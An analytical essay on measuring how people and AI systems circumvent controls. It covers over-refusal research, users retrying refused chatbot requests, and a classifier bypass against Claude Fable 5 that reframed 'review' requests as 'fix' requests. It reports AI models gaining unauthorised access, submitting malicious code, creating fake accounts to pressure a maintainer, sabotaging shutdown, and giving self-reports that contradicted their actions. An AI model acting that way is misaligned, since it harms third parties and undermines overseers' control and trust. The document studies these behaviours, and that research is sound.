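Incident records often lack a denominator, the number of occasions on which an incident could have happened. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that a raw count depends on how readily people notice and report incidents, how much they use the systems, and how often a given amount of use causes harm. If a company records 50 circumventions one year and 100 the next, its controls may have become weaker, or its customers may have used the product twice as much. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of automated cars, whose crash counts measure risk only when combined with the distance driven. Severe crashes are so rare that showing a difference in safety takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

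Public collections of incidents are also biased by what gets reported. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, warns that its counts depend on who publishes and that people seldom report controls that worked. Its counts therefore don't measure how well controls work. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that incident databases depend on media coverage and overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies.

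Researchers can avoid this problem by recording uneventful cases too. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* used disguised observation of nurses at four Dutch hospitals between 2014 and 2016. The researchers recorded individual administrations of medicine, with or without a workaround, so they could compare the conditions in which nurses followed the procedure with those in which they departed from it. Because the observation was disguised, nurses were also less likely to change their behavior for the observer.

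Other circumventions are never recorded, or are recorded but go unnoticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The instructions described the tests as simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

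Anthropic could search again because it still had the transcripts, but many employers have no equivalent record of what their staff do. According to *How Users Employ Workarounds in Software Forms* (2025), a common way to find workarounds in software is to log people's actions and compare them with the intended process. This works only if the workaround changes the logged steps, and scanning a copied wristband doesn't change them.

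### One incident and its denominator

A vivid case can make a circumvention seem typical when nobody has counted the cases where it did not happen. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

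AISI's *Incident Report* states that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs (8%). According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of these were among Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), which leaves one in the other 79 runs. These figures don't measure the rate in ordinary use, because all the runs came from one challenge, with internet access on and some safeguards off.

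The test's design may explain part of the behaviour. According to AISI, as reported by Cyber Daily, the tasks were misconfigured and had no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. The fault would then be the lack of a legitimate way to complete the tasks. But this does not explain why Mythos 5 acted this way so much more often than the other models. Mythos 5 may have been more willing to use such methods, or the others may have been less able to.

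AISI did not need to settle this before making its tests more secure. It argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. When a circumvention could injure people, an organisation should usually close the route immediately, while it investigates the cause. The diagnosis still matters for deciding what to do about the model and the task.

### Planted cases

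Researchers can measure a control's error rates by planting test cases, because they know whether each case is harmful and how many people or systems encountered it. Planting dangerous cases, as Anthropic did in its test of permission prompts, gives the false negative rate, and planting harmless ones gives the false positive rate. Researchers also give agents tasks that no honest method can complete, so any pass must be a circumvention.

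Planted cases have to resemble real ones. If attackers use subtler wording than the testers do, the filter will score higher on the planted requests than it would on real ones. People and models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. A planted case can show that a control fails without showing why, so investigators often need to vary the case to find the cause.

### Near-identical cases

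When two cases differ in only one respect, comparing them can reveal what causes a difference in behaviour. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The models might value their own survival, in which case the control is sound but the model is unwilling to comply. Or the instructions might not have made clear whether the task or the shutdown took priority.

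Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested these explanations on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to solve maths problems and submit its answers at the end. Partway through, it was told that requesting the next problem would shut it down. The researchers ran each version of the test 1,000 times.

| Version | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
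| Advance warning that a shutdown may come and that the model must allow it | 84% |
| Statement that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same statement, and news that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown after the answers are in | 100% |

If the model had been protecting itself, the threat of replacement should have reduced compliance, and moving the shutdown to the end should have made little difference. The results fit a conflict between instructions much better. The model could not both finish its task and accept the shutdown, which resembles a missing legitimate route. The 7% figure also overstates the original non-compliance, because the researchers counted every response except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliant, including attempts to save results or submit answers early.

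A reader commented on the post that the results allow another interpretation. The model may understand that avoiding shutdown helps it finish almost any task, but give explicit instructions more weight. Clear instructions would then suppress the behaviour without removing the reasoning behind it, and that reasoning might return in situations that no instruction covers. One of the researchers answered that the results don't rule out a general tendency to avoid shutdown but no longer provide evidence for one. Clearer instructions also reduced resistance in Palisade's larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, but they didn't eliminate it. The comparison therefore identifies ambiguity as a major cause in this test but cannot show that it is the only one.

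Controls that act on a score often treat nearly identical cases differently. Facebook's software rates how likely a comment is to break the rules and deletes it if the score passes a threshold. Comments just above and just below the threshold are much alike, but the software usually deletes only those above it. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, used this difference to study enforcement of the rule against violence and incitement in a set of 412 million comments. This let them avoid leaving harmful comments up at random, as an ordinary experiment would have required.

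After a deletion, users posted less and broke the rules less. Their posting gradually recovered, but the fall in rule-breaking lasted. The researchers tracked the two separately, so they could tell that the deletions had deterred rule-breaking and had not simply driven users away. But they measured rule-breaking by how many later comments Facebook hid or deleted. A user who learned to word threats so that Facebook missed them would count as reformed. The method also measures the effect of deletion only for comments near the threshold, and flagrant abusers may respond differently.

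### Changing the control in stages

An operator can directly test whether people circumvent a control because complying takes too much time or effort. To do this, the operator makes compliance easier for some users, ideally chosen at random, and leaves the control as it is for others. If the explanation is right, circumvention should fall in the first group. The operator should change one thing at a time. If a company speeds up its approval process and announces tougher penalties in the same week, it will not know which change caused any drop in circumvention.

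Research on television piracy shows how such tests can mislead. In December 2007, the American network NBC's programmes left Apple's iTunes store after a pricing dispute. *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers* (Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues, 2010) compared piracy of these programmes with piracy of other networks' programmes, which stayed on sale. The removal increased piracy of NBC's programmes by 11.4%, or about 48,000 downloads a day, roughly twice the number customers had been buying from iTunes. When the programmes returned nine months later, piracy fell by a smaller amount that was not statistically significant.

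The researchers suggest that people face one-time obstacles when they start to pirate, such as learning to use the software or overcoming moral qualms, and that piracy is easy afterwards. In the terms used earlier, losing the legal route raised *c*, and the experience of piracy then lowered *g*. Restoring the route brought *c* back down but left *g* low. An operator who provides a legitimate route and sees little change may therefore be wrong to conclude that people never wanted one. NBC's return also coincided with the start of a new television season, which complicated the comparison.

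A new route may also fail because it doesn't meet people's needs. *The Effect of Subscription Video-on-Demand on Piracy* (Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and Smith, 2021) reports an experiment with a telecommunications company. The company gave ten film and television channels, free for 45 days, to randomly chosen households that had previously used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. On average, the gift did not change the households' likelihood of using BitTorrent, but it reduced that likelihood by 18% where the programmes matched a household's tastes. The better-matched households show that a missing route explained some of the piracy, though the average alone would suggest that households simply preferred it. Even in the better-matched households, most of the piracy continued when a suitable alternative was free.

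### Asking for reasons

Interviews can uncover circumventions that leave no record, and needs that an investigator would not have thought to test, but people must feel safe enough to describe them. Kirlappos and colleagues promised employees that the company would see only aggregated results, and the head of information security assured them that nobody would identify them or follow up. The interviewers asked employees about their awareness and experience of the security policies rather than pressing for confessions, and many workarounds emerged from the answers.

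People may justify themselves afterwards, so an investigator should check their accounts against other evidence. HSE suggests looking for makeshift changes to equipment, such as lengthened levers, extra labels or blocks of wood, which can be a sign of poor design. A worker who says a lever is out of reach is more believable if someone has already lengthened it.

An AI model's account of its own conduct needs checking. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the AISI incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. An investigator who relied on its reasoning during the task might have blamed an honest misunderstanding, and one who relied on its answers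 to direct questions might have expected no attack. The researchers recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence of a fault in the model, even if its reasoning mentions a simulation.

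## Users who try again after a refusal

Chatbot users can circumvent a control more easily than nurses or machine operators can, because rewording a question takes seconds and rarely carries a penalty. Developers can also compare the reworded request with the original. If only the reworded request succeeds, the differences between the two may show what triggered the refusal.

### How harmless wording comes to trigger a refusal

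Developers usually teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. Some examples pair a harmful request with a refusal, and others pair a harmless request with a helpful answer. Training reduces a weighted sum of the model's errors on the two sets:

*total loss = α × (loss on harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests)*

The loss measures how far the model's output is from the example answer, and a higher α puts more weight on refusing harmful requests.

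This procedure doesn't mark which part of a harmful request made it harmful. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help with a fake testimonial video. Training pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the model may come to associate harmless phrases in it, such as "Can you help me" and "create a video", with refusing. To test this, the researchers removed the harmful parts from training requests and gave a model what was left. The model refused 3.6% of these harmless remainders before the training and 71.4% afterwards, even with α at only 0.2. When the researchers rewrote the remainders to resemble the training requests less, the trained model refused 45.4% of them.

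The researchers then paired the harmless remainders with helpful answers and used them as training examples. When 248 of these replaced about 22,000 general examples, refusals of school maths problems fell from 95.8% to 1.0%, but the model also answered 8.0% of the harmful requests in one benchmark, up from 1.4%. The researchers trained small models, so the results explain how over-refusal can arise but don't measure it in commercial chatbots.

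Other refusals come from a separate safety classifier, and the user may then see an error message instead of a reply. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. A separate filter blocked about 2% of the requests, and the models themselves declined 77%. A classifier that learns from examples can pick up accidental associations too, and its developer may have chosen to block borderline requests as a safety margin.

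Changing a single word in a request can change whether a model refuses it. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless requests that open models refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym that kept the meaning. Refusal rates fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points. Changing single words also made the models answer more harmful requests. Sensitivity to wording therefore causes models both to refuse harmless requests and to answer harmful ones, and a more lenient setting would reduce the first error only by increasing the second.

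### Measuring over-refusal

XSTest, a benchmark from 2024, pairs safe prompts that contain alarming words with matching unsafe prompts. A safe prompt might ask how to "kill" a frozen computer program. According to *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), XSTest's creators blamed refusals of safe prompts on "lexical overfitting", or sensitivity to certain words instead of meaning. OR-Bench, published in 2025, extended the approach to 80,000 prompts, and its results showed that safer models tended to over-refuse more. Researchers still use both benchmarks. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) labels each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and counts both types of refusal towards the over-refusal rate.

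Chat logs suggest that refusals have become rarer in some everyday uses. In the logs that Kireyev (2026) analysed in *RAW*, refusals made up 21.8% of replies from a Llama 2 model in 2023, 4.2% from GPT-4o in 2024 and 1.9% from GPT-4.1 mini in 2025. These figures don't establish a trend in over-refusal, because the models served different users on different websites and the figures include justified refusals. Over-refusal had not disappeared by 2026, since models such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 refused some of OR-Bench's harmless prompts in the synonym experiment.

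Over-refusal rates for the models of 2026 depend heavily on the prompts, so no single rate describes these models. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested 19 models on biology research prompts, concludes that refusal rates rank models wrongly. A model may refuse rarely because it distinguishes research from misuse well, or because it has few safeguards. The benchmark therefore includes 15 separate prompts that a model should refuse. By its standard, a well-aligned model refuses at least 95% of them.

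### Who tries again, and why

Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened 3,270 British adults in June and July 2024 and analysed answers from 906 who used chatbots at least weekly (*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*). Of these, 351 had been refused an output, and 231 of them had tried to get it anyway. Those 231 were 28% of the people who answered the question and about two thirds of those who had been refused.

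They gave three motives about equally often: 129 wanted to explore the chatbot's capabilities and boundaries, 121 wanted entertainment and 120 wanted specific information. Some gave more than one. The first two motives resemble Reason's optimising violations and are weak evidence of whether the refusal was a mistake. Wanting information is better evidence, but either the pharmacist or the poisoner could have that motive. Two people added reasons that point more clearly to over-refusal. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and the other said that the chatbot "had interpreted my input incorrectly".

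Grosse and Ebert define jailbreaking broadly, as an attempt to overcome a system's built-in limitations, so someone who politely asks again counts, whether or not the second attempt works. They suggest that "exploring a new technology" may describe most of these attempts better. The survey was anonymous, but it still relied on people remembering and admitting what they did. Grosse and Ebert asked whether people had ever tried again, so the results don't show what share of refusals lead to a retry, which an operator would need for the calculation in the previous section.

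### Leaving and retrying

Kireyev's study uses conversation logs to estimate how a refusal affects what users do next. A chatbot's output is partly random, so it may refuse a request in one conversation and answer it in another. One prompt, which asks for the synopsis of an invented cartoon episode, appears word for word in ten conversations with a version of GPT-4 Turbo. The model refused nine times and answered once. When users are refused or answered by chance, comparing what the two groups do next shows the effect of a refusal, much as an experiment would.

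Exact repeats of a prompt are too rare to support the whole analysis, so Kireyev also matched near-identical prompts and used a statistical model to adjust for each prompt's content and its risk score from a moderation tool. The adjustment matters because people who send risky prompts often stop early whatever the reply. For one AI model, the raw gap between refused and answered users in how often they sent another message was 21 percentage points. After adjustment, the estimated gap was 3 points, and the true gap could be zero.

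The study covered 15 models and used three pools of conversations from two public chat collections. Four GPT models appeared in two pools each, which gave 19 combinations of model and pool. Of these, 13 had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of the 13, a refusal made users about 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect.

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of those six, refusals appeared to raise continued use by 8.2 points, though the uncertainty ranged from a fall of 5.9 to a rise of 22.2. Of the follow-up messages that contained text, 78% repeated the refused request or escalated it. When Kireyev matched refused prompts only with prompts from other users, the estimate fell to 1.9 points. He attributes the apparent rise to persistent users rather than to anything about the model.

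Retrying was common elsewhere too. Across the 13 combinations, 58% of the follow-ups that contained text repeated or rephrased the refused request, and another 20% used jailbreak-style tactics. Users who continue after a refusal are therefore often still trying to get the answer.

A refusal can make some users leave and others try again, and these effects can cancel out in a count of users who send another message. Suppose that 40 of 100 users would send another message after getting an answer, and the other 60 would stop because they had what they wanted. If all 100 were refused instead, 15 of the 40 would leave and 15 of the 60 would try again. The total would still be 40, so the measured effect would be zero, although the refusal changed what 30 people did.

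A user who leaves has complied with the control in that conversation. The refusal may have deterred a poisoner or lost a pharmacist, and either might have gone to an unrestricted model. A retry shows that the user still wants something and thinks another attempt is worth the effort, and it also leaves evidence of what changed:

- If a synonym turns a refusal into an answer, the control was probably responding to the word.
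- If the user adds a job or a purpose, the control may have responded to relevant information, though the claim could be false.
- If the same text succeeds the second time, the difference was probably chance.

A single success after rewording can also be due to chance. A developer should therefore run both versions of the prompt many times before concluding that the wording made the difference, as Zhang and colleagues did by collecting at least ten answers to each prompt.

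Kireyev's figures may not apply to ordinary consumer products, because the two collections came from research websites that attracted enthusiasts and testers. The method also works poorly for the strictest models. Llama 2 refused 68% of the risky prompts, often so predictably that few comparable prompts got an answer, so Kireyev had to leave it out of the main results.

### When the text cannot reveal the purpose

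Rewording gives the clearest evidence against a control when a user who needs the same thing gets a different answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3 model, which fully answered a technical question about igniting a material used in fireworks but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information. The answer was a false negative if the information was too dangerous to give, and the refusal was a false positive if it was safe. Anyone can change their wording, yet both responses could be right only if the wording were reliable evidence about the person asking.

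One reply is that a model has only the text to go on, so even a perfect reader could not tell a pharmacist from a poisoner if both typed the same sentence. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) make this point in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*. They surveyed 95 people about seven such requests, telling them that refusing could fail ordinary users and that answering could help malicious ones.

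| What the user asks for, and why | Should answer | Neutral or unsure | Should refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| How scammers obtain personal information, to prevent it | 56.9% | 28.4% | 14.7% |
| Common scams, to check whether parents have fallen for one | 53.7% | 32.6% | 13.7% |
| Gaslighting tactics, to recognise manipulation | 49.5% | 37.9% | 12.6% |
| How a burglar carried out a reported crime, from curiosity | 47.4% | 29.5% | 23.1% |
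| How hackers broke into a website in the news | 23.2% | 42.1% | 34.7% |
| How someone made a bomb in a school laboratory | 12.6% | 21.1% | 66.3% |
| Names of pornographic websites, to block them for a child | 9.5% | 17.9% | 72.6% |

The request that respondents most wanted refused came from a parent trying to block websites, so a protective purpose was not always enough to persuade them. They may have doubted the stated purpose or objected to the content itself. In a separate question, 66.3% said a model had refused a request they considered legitimate. The sample is small, and the survey measured what people expect from a model, not which answers are safe.

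The reply is correct about identical texts, but a model should still treat two phrasings of the same request consistently. Better training can reduce the inconsistency, but it can't help the model distinguish between two people who send the same words. In those cases, the developer has to decide how much any answer should contain or obtain evidence from outside the text.

### Partial answers and stated reasons

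The form of a refusal also affects how people react to it. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to play users with harmless or malicious motives and rate chatbot responses, for a total of 3,840 ratings. Each response was a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a redirection to a safer topic, a partial answer with general information but no usable details, or a full answer.

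People liked full answers best, even when they were playing someone malicious, so their satisfaction is a poor guide to safety. Of the alternatives, they disliked partial answers least, which reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. Explanations came next, slightly ahead of redirections, and rated particularly well on transparency. The assigned motive made little difference to the ratings overall. However, six reward models, which score answers during training, often ranked partial answers lowest among the types of refusal. Developers who rely on such scores may therefore train models to avoid the type of refusal that users mind least.

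The participants were Americans playing assigned roles, and they rated single responses written in advance. A real user with a deadline may care more about the missing detail than about the tone. The partial answers were also deliberately vague and didn't say that anything was missing, a drawback the ratings may not capture. A pharmacist who gets such an answer may think the model can't provide more, and so may not try again or complain. Retries could then drop because users notice the control less often, rather than because it makes fewer mistakes.

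Stating a reason avoids that problem, but the reason has to be useful. In tests by Li and colleagues, 70% of the models' refusals gave an ethical reason, 23% gave none, and only 6% cited the developer's rules. The requests were harmful, so moral objections were often appropriate. But an honest user who gets the same objection by mistake doesn't learn what information would change the model's answer. A more constructive 39% of the refusals offered a safer alternative. The study examined only the wording of refusals, not how users responded to it.

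### Safe completions

OpenAI's safe completions, which it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, shift the focus of training from whether a request looks malicious to whether the answer is safe. A model can answer fully, give general guidance that leaves out dangerous detail, or refuse while offering alternatives. During reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, each answer to a safety-related request receives this reward:

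*reward = helpfulness × safety*

Helpfulness and safety are each scored from 0 to 1. Suppose a full answer to a dangerous question scores 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, while general advice with a safe alternative might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. This rewards the model for helping as far as the rules allow, and making the question sound harmless does not improve a dangerous answer's score. The user's words still matter in one case. If someone states an intention to cause harm, OpenAI's policy requires a refusal even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

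Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The fairest comparison used two experimental models that differed only in whether they were trained to refuse or to give safe completions. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. It was about as safe on the rest, except that it was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illegal activity. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of its answers safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%.

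GPT-5 improved on o3 by 9 percentage points for safety on dual-use prompts. The two models differ in many other ways, so safe completions may explain only part of the improvement. GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less harmful. In a test on biological risks, 14.7% of them could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

These tests graded individual answers, so they don't show whether users retried less often. Refusal benchmarks may also miss a change from flat refusals to useful general advice. *BioTIER* (2026), which tested 52 models on biological risks, counts generic information in place of the requested content as a refusal, so a model that made this change could get the same score as before. Later work keeps the refusal but tries to make it more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, steers models towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

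Some honest users need the detail that a safe completion leaves out. A pharmacist checking a fatal dose gains little from general advice about medicines and still has a reason to reword the question. The text alone cannot show whether the person asking is a pharmacist or a poisoner, so answering only the pharmacist requires evidence from elsewhere, such as a system of verified access for professionals.

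## The Claude Fable 5 bypass and its competing diagnoses

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it had no verified-access system for most of the professionals whose questions resemble an attacker's. The model was very good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, so Anthropic offered it in two forms. A small group of vetted organisations got Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, through Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software. Everyone else got Fable 5, the same underlying model with safety classifiers that, by design, also blocked a good deal of harmless work. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on both after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past the classifiers.

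### A deliberately wide margin

The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, the system sent it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and told the user. (*Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 also had one undisclosed limit, on AI research, which Anthropic quickly made visible after protests.) The fallback reduces *c*, the burden of complying, because a blocked user still gets an answer and loses only the difference in capability between the two models.

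Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why its classifiers have a safety margin. A classifier sometimes misjudges a request, and a jailbreak can make a dangerous request look safer than it is. If the classifier blocked only the requests it judged dangerous, each of these mistakes would let something dangerous through. Anthropic therefore also blocks many harmless requests that are closer to the dangerous ones, so someone can bypass the classifier without getting anything dangerous. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

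Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, partly to save time. According to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. People in other fields got the model sooner as a result, while the restrictions mostly affected biologists and security professionals.

After the model's return in July, Anthropic published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to distinguish.

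| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attacks that test a system's defences), writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted people |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
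| Benign | Debugging, fixing simple or known vulnerabilities, analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

### Complaints from defenders

Security professionals soon reported that the classifiers were interrupting routine defensive work. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told the trade magazine CSO that the system had rerouted his ordinary work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes an open letter in which dozens of practitioners called the model's oversensitivity "a source of humor in the cyber community on launch day".

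Anthropic had said in its launch announcement that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A tester quoted in SecurityBrief, a technology news site, took this to mean a false-positive rate of about 5% and reported that legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards far more often. Both can be true, because Anthropic's figure averages over everyone who used the model. If 3% of sessions involved security work and the classifiers interrupted all of those and no others, the average would be only 3%, even though no security professional could finish a session on the stronger model. Anthropic's figure also includes justified blocks, so it isn't an error rate for any group.

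The complaints don't establish an error rate either, since people whose work went smoothly had little reason to write about it. But Anthropic did not dispute that the safeguards caught some harmless requests, and had warned at launch that this would happen and would frustrate some users.

### "Review" and "fix"

The fullest public description of the Amazon tests comes from Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty programme. Anthropic gave her the research paper privately and asked for her opinion, which she published in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* through her company, Luta Security. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with planted ones, and asked it to review the code for security issues. It refused, but when they asked it to fix the code, it did. They then turned its output into scripts for testing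 the repairs through several manual steps. Anthropic adds that in one case the model produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability.

The export controls of 12 June required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

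### Had the safeguard failed?

According to CyberScoop, the reports from Amazon and another security researcher alarmed the Trump administration, which concluded that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. That reasoning is correct to a point, since adversaries can use the same prompts as researchers. Anthropic had also made the safeguards its main argument for releasing such a capable model. There were other reasons for concern at launch. The UK AI Security Institute had made progress in brief testing towards a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* reported that some experts warned the safeguards might not be sufficient.

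However, the government's reasoning shows only that adversaries could get what the researchers got, not whether that was dangerous. CyberScoop reports the reasoning second-hand, without an official analysis that outsiders could check. Senator Mark Warner accepts that export restrictions on AI models may sometimes be justified, but he complained that the administration had not followed a transparent process based on risk. He also questioned whether its hostility towards Anthropic had played a part.

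Moussouris denied that the researchers had bypassed anything. She argued that defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. In her view, the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", and any attempt would only make the model less useful for that work.

Other evidence supports her claim that fixing code was an ordinary use of the model. Endor Labs, a security company, tested Fable 5 on repairing vulnerabilities in real code. WireByte's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), which summarised the results the day before the export controls, reports that the model attempted all 200 tasks without a safety refusal. Anthropic's categories also list fixing simple or known vulnerabilities as benign.

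Yet the researchers did circumvent a control, as this reference uses the term. Fable 5 had refused to look for vulnerabilities, and they got it to identify some in a way its designers had not intended. The result could also help attackers, despite the defensive wording. Much of the world's software is open source, so an attacker can ask a model to fix a program that other people are running and learn its weaknesses from the repairs. Moussouris replies that defenders gain more than attackers from finding bugs. She also expected many other models to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "within months", thereby conceding that the two were ahead in June.

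The open letter adds less support than the number of signatures suggests. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, and wrote that her co-signers had not yet seen it. They could judge from experience whether other models did similar work, but could not confirm her account of the tests.

Anthropic ran a more direct check by giving the same tasks to weaker models. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only the safety margin and had not exposed any ability unique to Fable 5.

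This comparison is good evidence that the researchers' results gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic had a strong interest in the finding because its best model was off the market, but anyone with access to the paper and the other models could repeat the test. The comparison is weaker evidence about what the same bypass could have produced. The researchers used known vulnerabilities and ones they had planted, and models that can all find these may still differ greatly in their ability to find harder ones. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model. The decisive test would be to ask Fable 5 to fix code containing flaws that only Mythos 5 can find, and see whether it reveals them. *Redeploying Fable 5* does not report such a test.

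A model has to find a flaw to fix it, so the two requests were for much the same information and one of the responses was wrong, as with o3 and the fireworks question. The refusal was a false positive if the flaw was easy to find, and the repair was a false negative if only Fable 5 could have found it. Anthropic's policy depends on how hard a vulnerability is to find, but nobody can tell this from the wording of a request, and often nobody knows until a model has looked. In terms of the five explanations above, the control both blocked too much and measured the wrong thing.

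### What the new classifier fixed

Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier aimed at the behaviour in the report. It says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. It also says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. All of this comes from Anthropic, including the government researchers' opinion. Anthropic said the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often.

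Moussouris had therefore been wrong that nobody could block the behaviour but right about who would be hurt by blocking it. The security benefit is less clear, because requests that the new classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request, a user who submits the code from the Amazon report can still learn about its flaws. The classifier would improve security if asking Fable 5 to fix harder code could expose flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss. That is possible, but Anthropic's comparison did not test it.

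The 99% figure applies to one technique. It doesn't measure how well the classifier handles other requests for the same information, which an attacker will try once one wording is blocked. The repair helped access to the model more than it demonstrably improved security, since the government lifted the export controls once the new classifier was ready.

### Grading a jailbreak

The dispute was hard to settle partly because AI companies and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An assessor scores four criteria:

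- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort, and how little skill with AI models, an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can learn the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work scores 0.

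The sum of the scores gives a level: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and assigns CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor can raise the calculated level, for example because no fix will be ready soon or because the jailbreak exposed one especially dangerous vulnerability, but cannot lower it.

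One of Anthropic's examples is a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a real vulnerability in common logging software. The vulnerability became public in December 2021, and the jailbreak would have been serious then if no other tool could find the flaw. Today every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would give an attacker a capability gain of zero and rate CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

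The Amazon bypass would apparently rate CJS-0 by this standard if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. Its first step was easy to use and discover, which would normally raise the score, but neither criterion matters when the capability gain is zero. The rating therefore depends almost entirely on which vulnerabilities the assessor chooses for the test, and an assessor who tried only easy ones could give a dangerous technique the lowest rating.

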